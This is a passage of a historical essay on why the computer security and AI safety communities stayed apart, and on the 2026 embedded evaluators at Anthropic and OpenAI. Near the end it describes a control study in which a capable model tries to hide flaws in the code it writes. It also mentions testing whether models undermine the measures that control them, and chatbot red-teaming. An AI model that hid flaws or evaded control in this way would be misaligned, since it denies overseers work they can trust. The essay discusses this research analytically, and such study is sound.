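Outside evaluators came to AI companies in earnest in the autumn of 2026. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) announced that a METR team had begun to receive "employee-like access" and that METR would publish its risk assessments. Anthropic said it could not publish all the evidence about its safety work, because some of it would help malicious people or was commercially sensitive. It wanted outsiders to see the evidence and publish their conclusions, roughly the arrangement the Orange Book set up between computer makers and the public.

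METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) soon showed the limits of the resemblance. METR found that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before. Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, because it might help other AI developers. METR was allowed to disclose the removals and published a table of what it could and could not discuss. When a committee of the British parliament asked about the missing material, White (2026), Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, declined to supply it and accepted that this made METR's work hard for others to verify. Orange Book reports had gaps too, but anyone could look up what a B2 system had to do, whereas no such list exists for an AI company.

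OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors in November. A team of six from Apollo Research will spend four months at OpenAI investigating whether models try to undermine the measures that keep them under control, according to Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's own alignment tests. This is comparable in length to the testing that the Orange Book required.

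The terms are stricter than Anthropic's. Apollo may publish what OpenAI's employees tell it only if the company formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, though Apollo may say when the company has refused. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, approved of the assessors but thought the terms gave less than the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised in September. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) also found the programme much more restrictive than Altman had promised.

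Anderson would have asked who paid the evaluators. METR says it took no money from Anthropic for its November report, although it accepted free use of Anthropic's models, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Under Anthropic's own criteria, evaluators should not own its shares or depend on it financially. This avoids the worst fault of the Common Criteria, but Anthropic still chooses its evaluators and can dismiss them. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) answered "No", partly for that reason and partly because METR's staff are socially close to people at AI companies. An accountant who had lived with or dated the people being audited would normally have to withdraw.

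Those friendships come partly from the small early alignment community. METR grew out of the Alignment Research Center, and Jacob Steinhardt, whom Muehlhauser interviewed in 2014 and 2015, co-founded Transluce. That community supplied some of the people, but the idea of putting them inside the companies seems to have come from elsewhere. When Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed it in September 2026, he cited the precedent of banking, where supervisors sometimes work alongside a bank's employees.

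Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argued that tests of a finished model could not have caught problems like a recent incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, because the trouble arose much earlier in development. The Orange Book's evaluators had reached a similar conclusion by 1985, and they advised makers while a product was still being designed because security is very hard to add late. Apollo probably learned this from a series of incidents, as the Pentagon had learned it when its testers kept breaking into computers.

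Nobody has yet replaced the standard itself. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, warned that talk of auditing AI companies was premature because nobody has settled methods for measuring whether an AI might try to escape human control. The government's timetable also puts auditors before standards. The six companies agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026 and to have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027. They will also hire their own auditors, the arrangement Anderson blamed for the failures of the Common Criteria. The accord behind these dates is not binding (Political Wire, *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines*, 2026).

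Standards of this kind have taken much longer in the past. The Pentagon assembled its first task force on the security of shared computers in October 1967, and the first edition of the Orange Book came out nearly sixteen years later.

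## Why the two communities stayed largely separate

AI safety researchers took up most of the security field's methods only after companies had AI products that strangers could attack. One explanation for the earlier distance is that the two communities had nothing to work on together. Another is that security work deals with present attacks and assumes an attacker. AI safety writers also used blogs instead of refereed conferences, and many people thought they sounded like science fiction. Surveillance also took up much of the attention that security people had for public questions.

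The two communities stayed separate partly because both were small at first, and small groups can fail to meet by chance. In *An Interview with Eugene H. Spafford* (Yost, 2013), Spafford, a security researcher at Purdue University, said that in 1998 the United States was producing about three doctorates a year in computer security, and that two of the three graduates then left the country. The Singularity Institute began in 2000 with three founders. By 2013, though, about 90 Purdue faculty members had ties to Spafford's security centre, so chance cannot explain much of the later separation.

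### What two veterans complained about

Yost recorded the interview for a computer security history project at the University of Minnesota's Charles Babbage Institute. Five months earlier he had interviewed Peter Neumann, the moderator of the RISKS Digest (Yost, 2013, *An Interview with Peter G. Neumann*). Both interviewees had worked on security for decades and had firm opinions about what was wrong with it.

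Neumann complained that there was "very little effort to do long-term research" and that the same mistakes kept coming back. Programs still had buffer overflows, in which data spills past the space meant for it, although the designers of Multics had largely prevented them in 1965. Spafford mostly complained about money. He said people "just don't want to pay for security", and that he had repeatedly failed to get support for ideas that others took up ten or fifteen years later.

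AI comes up in both interviews, but only as a way of catching intruders and dishonest employees. In the 1980s Neumann's laboratory built a program to help the CIA spot staff who misused its computers, and then another that used an expert system, a kind of AI that applies rules written by specialists. (When the first program was nearly ready, the CIA said it had decided that it had no such staff. Neumann thought this was around the time of Aldrich Ames, the CIA officer who spied for Moscow.)

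Yost did not ask Neumann or Spafford about superintelligence, and people answering questions about their careers have little reason to bring it up. But he ended both interviews by asking what he had missed. Neumann mentioned electronic voting, health care and drones. Spafford took a break, made a list on his whiteboard, and then discussed his upbringing, ethics, government work and the value of a sense of humour, among other things.

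### Too busy with the present

In 1994 CIA staff led Spafford past armed guards to a computer that connected two secret networks. They told him its state-of-the-art security included Tripwire, which detects changes to files, and COPS, which looks for weaknesses in a system's settings. They did not know that two of his undergraduates had written these programs as summer projects. He was proud of the students but felt terrible that the CIA was relying on their work. Somebody with that experience could reasonably think that superintelligence was not the most urgent problem.

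Funding also discouraged researchers from looking far ahead. Spafford guessed that about one in eight proposals to the National Science Foundation's computer security programme succeeded. If each proposal takes a month to write, that is eight months of writing for each grant, and a proposal about machines that might exist in fifty years would presumably have done worse. Roger Schell also blamed incentives. In a January 2014 conversation, summarised in Steinhardt and Muehlhauser (2014), Muehlhauser said that the AI researchers he approached likewise would not study the long-term future of AI, because it was not going to affect their lives in the next five years.

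But some leading security researchers worked decades ahead. In 1973 Neumann began leading the design of the Provably Secure Operating System, or PSOS, for the National Security Agency. His team knew they could not build the hardware it needed. In 2013 he was using lessons from PSOS to build secure hardware and software from scratch, in the same DARPA programme as the SAFE project. Short-term pressure explains why few security researchers had time for superintelligence, but not why those who took a long view worked on other problems.

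### A system precise enough to be wrong

Szabo called AGI hopelessly vague, and other security people may have stayed away for the same reason. A simple version of this explanation, that they wanted real systems to take apart, fits hackers better than academics. When Spafford sent a paper on Tripwire to the field's leading symposium in the early 1990s, the reviewers wrote, "They've built this and it works, why are they submitting it to this conference?" and he concluded that they wanted proofs.

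Neumann's team never built PSOS, but they could study it because they had specified exactly what each part must do. They also checked the specification of another secure system's core, and in three hours the checks found security flaws in almost half of its 34 functions. Security researchers could therefore work on a system that did not exist, if its description was exact enough for them to show that it was wrong. Nobody had written such a description of an AGI. The idealised agent AIXI was defined exactly, but a flaw in it might not be a flaw in any machine an engineer could build.

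Steinhardt gave MIRI similar advice. He said people tend to work on what they can evaluate, so a good measure of progress would attract them. He wanted MIRI to show researchers a "next core difficulty" instead of telling them how important the whole subject was. The difficulty he proposed was turning what people intuitively want from a system into formal requirements. He also preferred to start with existing systems and move gradually to more complex ones.

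Muehlhauser doubted that this would fully reach the problem MIRI cared about, because he thought people could not keep testing and adjusting a self-improving AGI the way they can a self-driving car. If he was right, a version of the problem concrete enough for outsiders might have been a different problem from MIRI's.

Adversarial machine learning is the best evidence that security researchers needed something definite to study. They studied spam filters because spammers were already attacking the filters, and nobody had to persuade the researchers first that AI would transform the world.

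### Accidents, attackers and insiders

The different assumptions about attackers probably did not keep the two communities from talking, though they caused much argument once people did. Many security researchers were interested in unintended failures. Neumann told Yost that the whole ARPANET, the forerunner of the internet, once went down for four hours because of lost bits and a badly designed clean-up routine. The network's developers had said this could never happen. Neumann also quoted Lampson's view that an insecure system is not reliable and an unreliable one is not secure.

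Not every security specialist wanted to think like an attacker. Spafford refused to teach his students to break into systems, and he challenged anyone to produce peer-reviewed figures showing that breaking in was the best way to learn to defend them.

The closest thing in security to an AI with the wrong goals is an *insider*, somebody with legitimate access who misuses it. Spafford's group had studied a problem that would apply to both. A computer's records show what happened but not why, so without a policy on what users may do, nobody can reliably tell some intrusions from honest mistakes. DARPA still wanted Spafford to promise to try to find all intrusions. He refused because he thought finding them all was impossible, and he lost the funding at the end of the first year. Similarly, if an AI agent deletes a file, the log may not show whether the agent misunderstood its instructions or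 was hiding something.

But according to Neumann, almost all computer security research ignored insiders. Few people therefore worked in the part of the field with the most to offer AI safety, and MIRI would have had trouble finding them.

### How hackers became respectable

Superintelligence's poor reputation as a subject probably kept some security people away from it. In 2000 Peter Trei took care to tell the cypherpunks that Bill Joy was not a crank, and Sophos and Kaspersky wrote about the subject only after Elon Musk and other famous people had.

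Hackers once had a worse reputation. Goerzen and Coleman's *Wearing Many Hats*, a 2022 history that draws on dozens of interviews, describes how people whom governments, companies and journalists called anarchists and criminals became trusted experts within about a decade. They published the flaws they found, used publicity stunts to improve their image, and began calling themselves white, gray or black hats according to how willing they were to break the law. The Berkman Klein Center's *Security by Spectacle* credits a "select group" with winning over journalists. Adam Shostack, who was present for much of this, praised *Wearing Many Hats* on the Shostack + Friends Blog and had only a small correction.

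Some people in security did not welcome the hackers. Ranum (2000), a designer of early firewalls, predicted that security professionals would eventually "declare unrestricted war on hackers" with the help of lawyers and the police. Neumann recalled the well-known consultant Donn Parker saying publicly that there had been no meaningful research in computer security for twenty years. MIRI could not have won over the security community as a whole, because people in security did not agree on who belonged to that community or what it had achieved.

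Hackers had an advantage over AI safety writers because they could demonstrate the dangers they warned about. A hacker who says a product is unsafe can break into it while a reporter watches. Coleman and Goerzen write in *Anti Security* that hackers "shamed software vendors into patching their bugs". In 2005 nobody who worried about superintelligence could give a similar demonstration, so people judged the worry by the arguments and by who was making them.

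Science fiction seems to have put off fewer people than one might expect. Wei Dai came to the subject through a novel, and Spafford was a big fan of the genre. In the early 1990s the organiser of a conference on artificial life found Spafford's name while looking up computer viruses, and invited him. Spafford wrote a paper on whether viruses are alive and served for a while on the editorial board of the field's journal. He and a student then used ideas from artificial life to design programs that look for intruders. Artificial life must have sounded nearly as odd to most computer scientists as Friendly AI, but its researchers had invited Spafford and he found ideas in it that he could use.

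### A community that could do without outsiders

Muehlhauser attributed much of his difficulty with researchers to *inferential distance*, the number of steps of argument between what a listener already believes and the conclusion. Some AI researchers told him that AI was 300 years away, but turned out to have hardly thought about it. Steinhardt thought cultural distance might be the bigger problem. On MIRI's website he had quickly found claims he disagreed with, such as the orthogonality thesis, the idea that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any goal. He thought people could care about AI safety without accepting such claims. He found Yudkowsky's writing good at winning converts but poorly suited to sceptical researchers.

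The two men were discussing specialists in AI and program analysis, but security researchers may well have reacted the same way, since scepticism is part of their job.

MIRI wanted researchers who shared its concerns because of what it had seen at its workshops. Muehlhauser said that people who treated MIRI's problems as interesting puzzles could work all day on something closely related and produce nothing useful, and that most of the new ideas had come from people who were explicitly thinking about Friendly AI. This was a sensible way to choose staff, but it left little for cryptographers to do if they didn't share MIRI's concerns, even if they might have enjoyed the problems.

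MIRI's circle could also get by without such people. In *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues describe AI safety as an "epistemic community" with its own values and methods of producing knowledge. Its members sustain it through web forums, career advice, forecasts of AI progress, research papers and prize competitions. Hackers in the 1990s had to convince employers and software makers because they wanted jobs and wanted software flaws fixed, but a group with its own donors, forums and prizes has less need to convince outsiders. However, the paper is largely about the 2020s, when the donors were much richer, so its account fits MIRI's early years less well.

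By 2018 at the latest, the choice of forums over conferences was deliberate. Pablo (2022) quotes the founders of the AI Alignment Forum, who wrote that two decades earlier they might have invested in a conference or a journal. They thought an online forum would give them faster and more thorough peer review. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* suggests that the field may have lost some of academia's strengths along with its drawbacks.

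One reason the communities stayed separate was that university researchers had little to gain from joining discussions on blogs and mailing lists. Neumann pointed out that young academics need many papers to get tenure, and a long post on LessWrong does not count as one. The format explains less about why everybody else stayed away, because cypherpunks and hackers did much of their own work on mailing lists, and Neumann ran one.

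### Surveillance and encryption

The first newspaper story based on the documents Edward Snowden took from the National Security Agency appeared on 5 June 2013, two days after Yost interviewed Neumann. For the next few years, the best-known security specialists spent a good deal of their time on surveillance and encryption. Schneier helped the *Guardian* with the documents. In July 2015, six months after the Edge essays, Schneier, Ross Anderson, Neumann and twelve co-authors published a report against giving governments special access to encrypted messages.

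Snowden's disclosures cannot be the main cause of the separation, because the two communities had already been apart for thirteen years. The fight over encryption did not keep everyone away from AI either. Peter Eckersley, who worked for one of the main organisations in that fight, talked to Muehlhauser about advanced AI in August 2015.

Politics probably had more effect on how security people understood the danger. Trei's first worry about Joy's essay was that governments would use it against privacy and anonymity. Spafford wanted the government to put more of its effort into defending computers and less into breaking into them, and found that some of the responsible officials did not want to hear it. People with this experience had some reason to distrust any warning that seemed to call for more control over computers, whether or not it was true.

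### People who belonged to both

Hal Finney, Dai, Szabo, Mark Miller, Kemal Akman and Roman Yampolskiy all knew a good deal about security and took an interest in superintelligence. Security training therefore did not prevent people from taking the subject seriously, but it seldom led them to it. Dai worried about AI before he worked on cryptography, and Finney, Miller and Akman belonged to extropian or transhumanist circles.

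Yampolskiy most clearly came to the subject of superintelligence through security work, and he started with real programs, his poker bots. This is only one case, but it fits the idea that security researchers needed something to study more than they needed better arguments.

### What happened when the systems arrived

If that idea is right, the two groups should have had more contact once there were AI systems that worried both, even if their manners and venues stayed the same. This is roughly what happened. In June 2016 Steinhardt, Dario Amodei and four others published *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, which treated safety as the prevention of accidents in machine learning, such as a cleaning robot knocking over a vase because it can clean faster that way. Steinhardt had recommended a similar approach to MIRI two years earlier. The paper still listed security as a related subject rather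 than as part of its own. In 2017 Steinhardt co-wrote a paper on defending classifiers against poisoned training data, the kind of attack that the Berkeley researchers had tried on SpamBayes.

Chatbots brought far more security people into work on AI, because attacks on AI were now happening and companies would pay people to stop them. In August 2023, nine months after ChatGPT's release, more than 2,000 people at DEF CON tried to make chatbots from several companies misbehave, at an event the White House supported. In 2025 Nicholas Carlini, a security researcher who had broken many proposed defences for neural networks, joined Anthropic.

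The disagreement about attackers has narrowed too, mostly because some AI safety researchers adopted the security view. In December 2023 a group at Redwood Research, a safety nonprofit, published a study of *AI control*. They assumed that a capable model was trying to hide flaws in the code it wrote, and tested ways of catching it with a weaker model they trusted and limited human checking. This is an ordinary threat model with the AI as the insider. Researchers can work on it without believing that the model has bad goals, just as a bank can audit its cashiers without thinking they are thieves.

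Security may now have a better reputation than safety. In February 2025 the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and said the institute would focus on dangers such as cyberattacks and other crime.

Publication venues have changed less. The IEEE, an engineering association, started a conference on secure and trustworthy machine learning in 2023. But AI companies and their evaluators still publish much of their safety work on their own websites, and alignment researchers still post on their own forums.

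Most of the new contact between the two communities concerns existing systems. Security researchers can attack a chatbot, protect its weights or confine an agent, but they still have no exact description of a superintelligence to examine for flaws. MIRI always cared most about superintelligence, and lessons from present systems may not apply to it. Steinhardt warned in 2014 that work on easier problems might be "of an entirely different character" from work on harder ones, and Muehlhauser expected this to be common.
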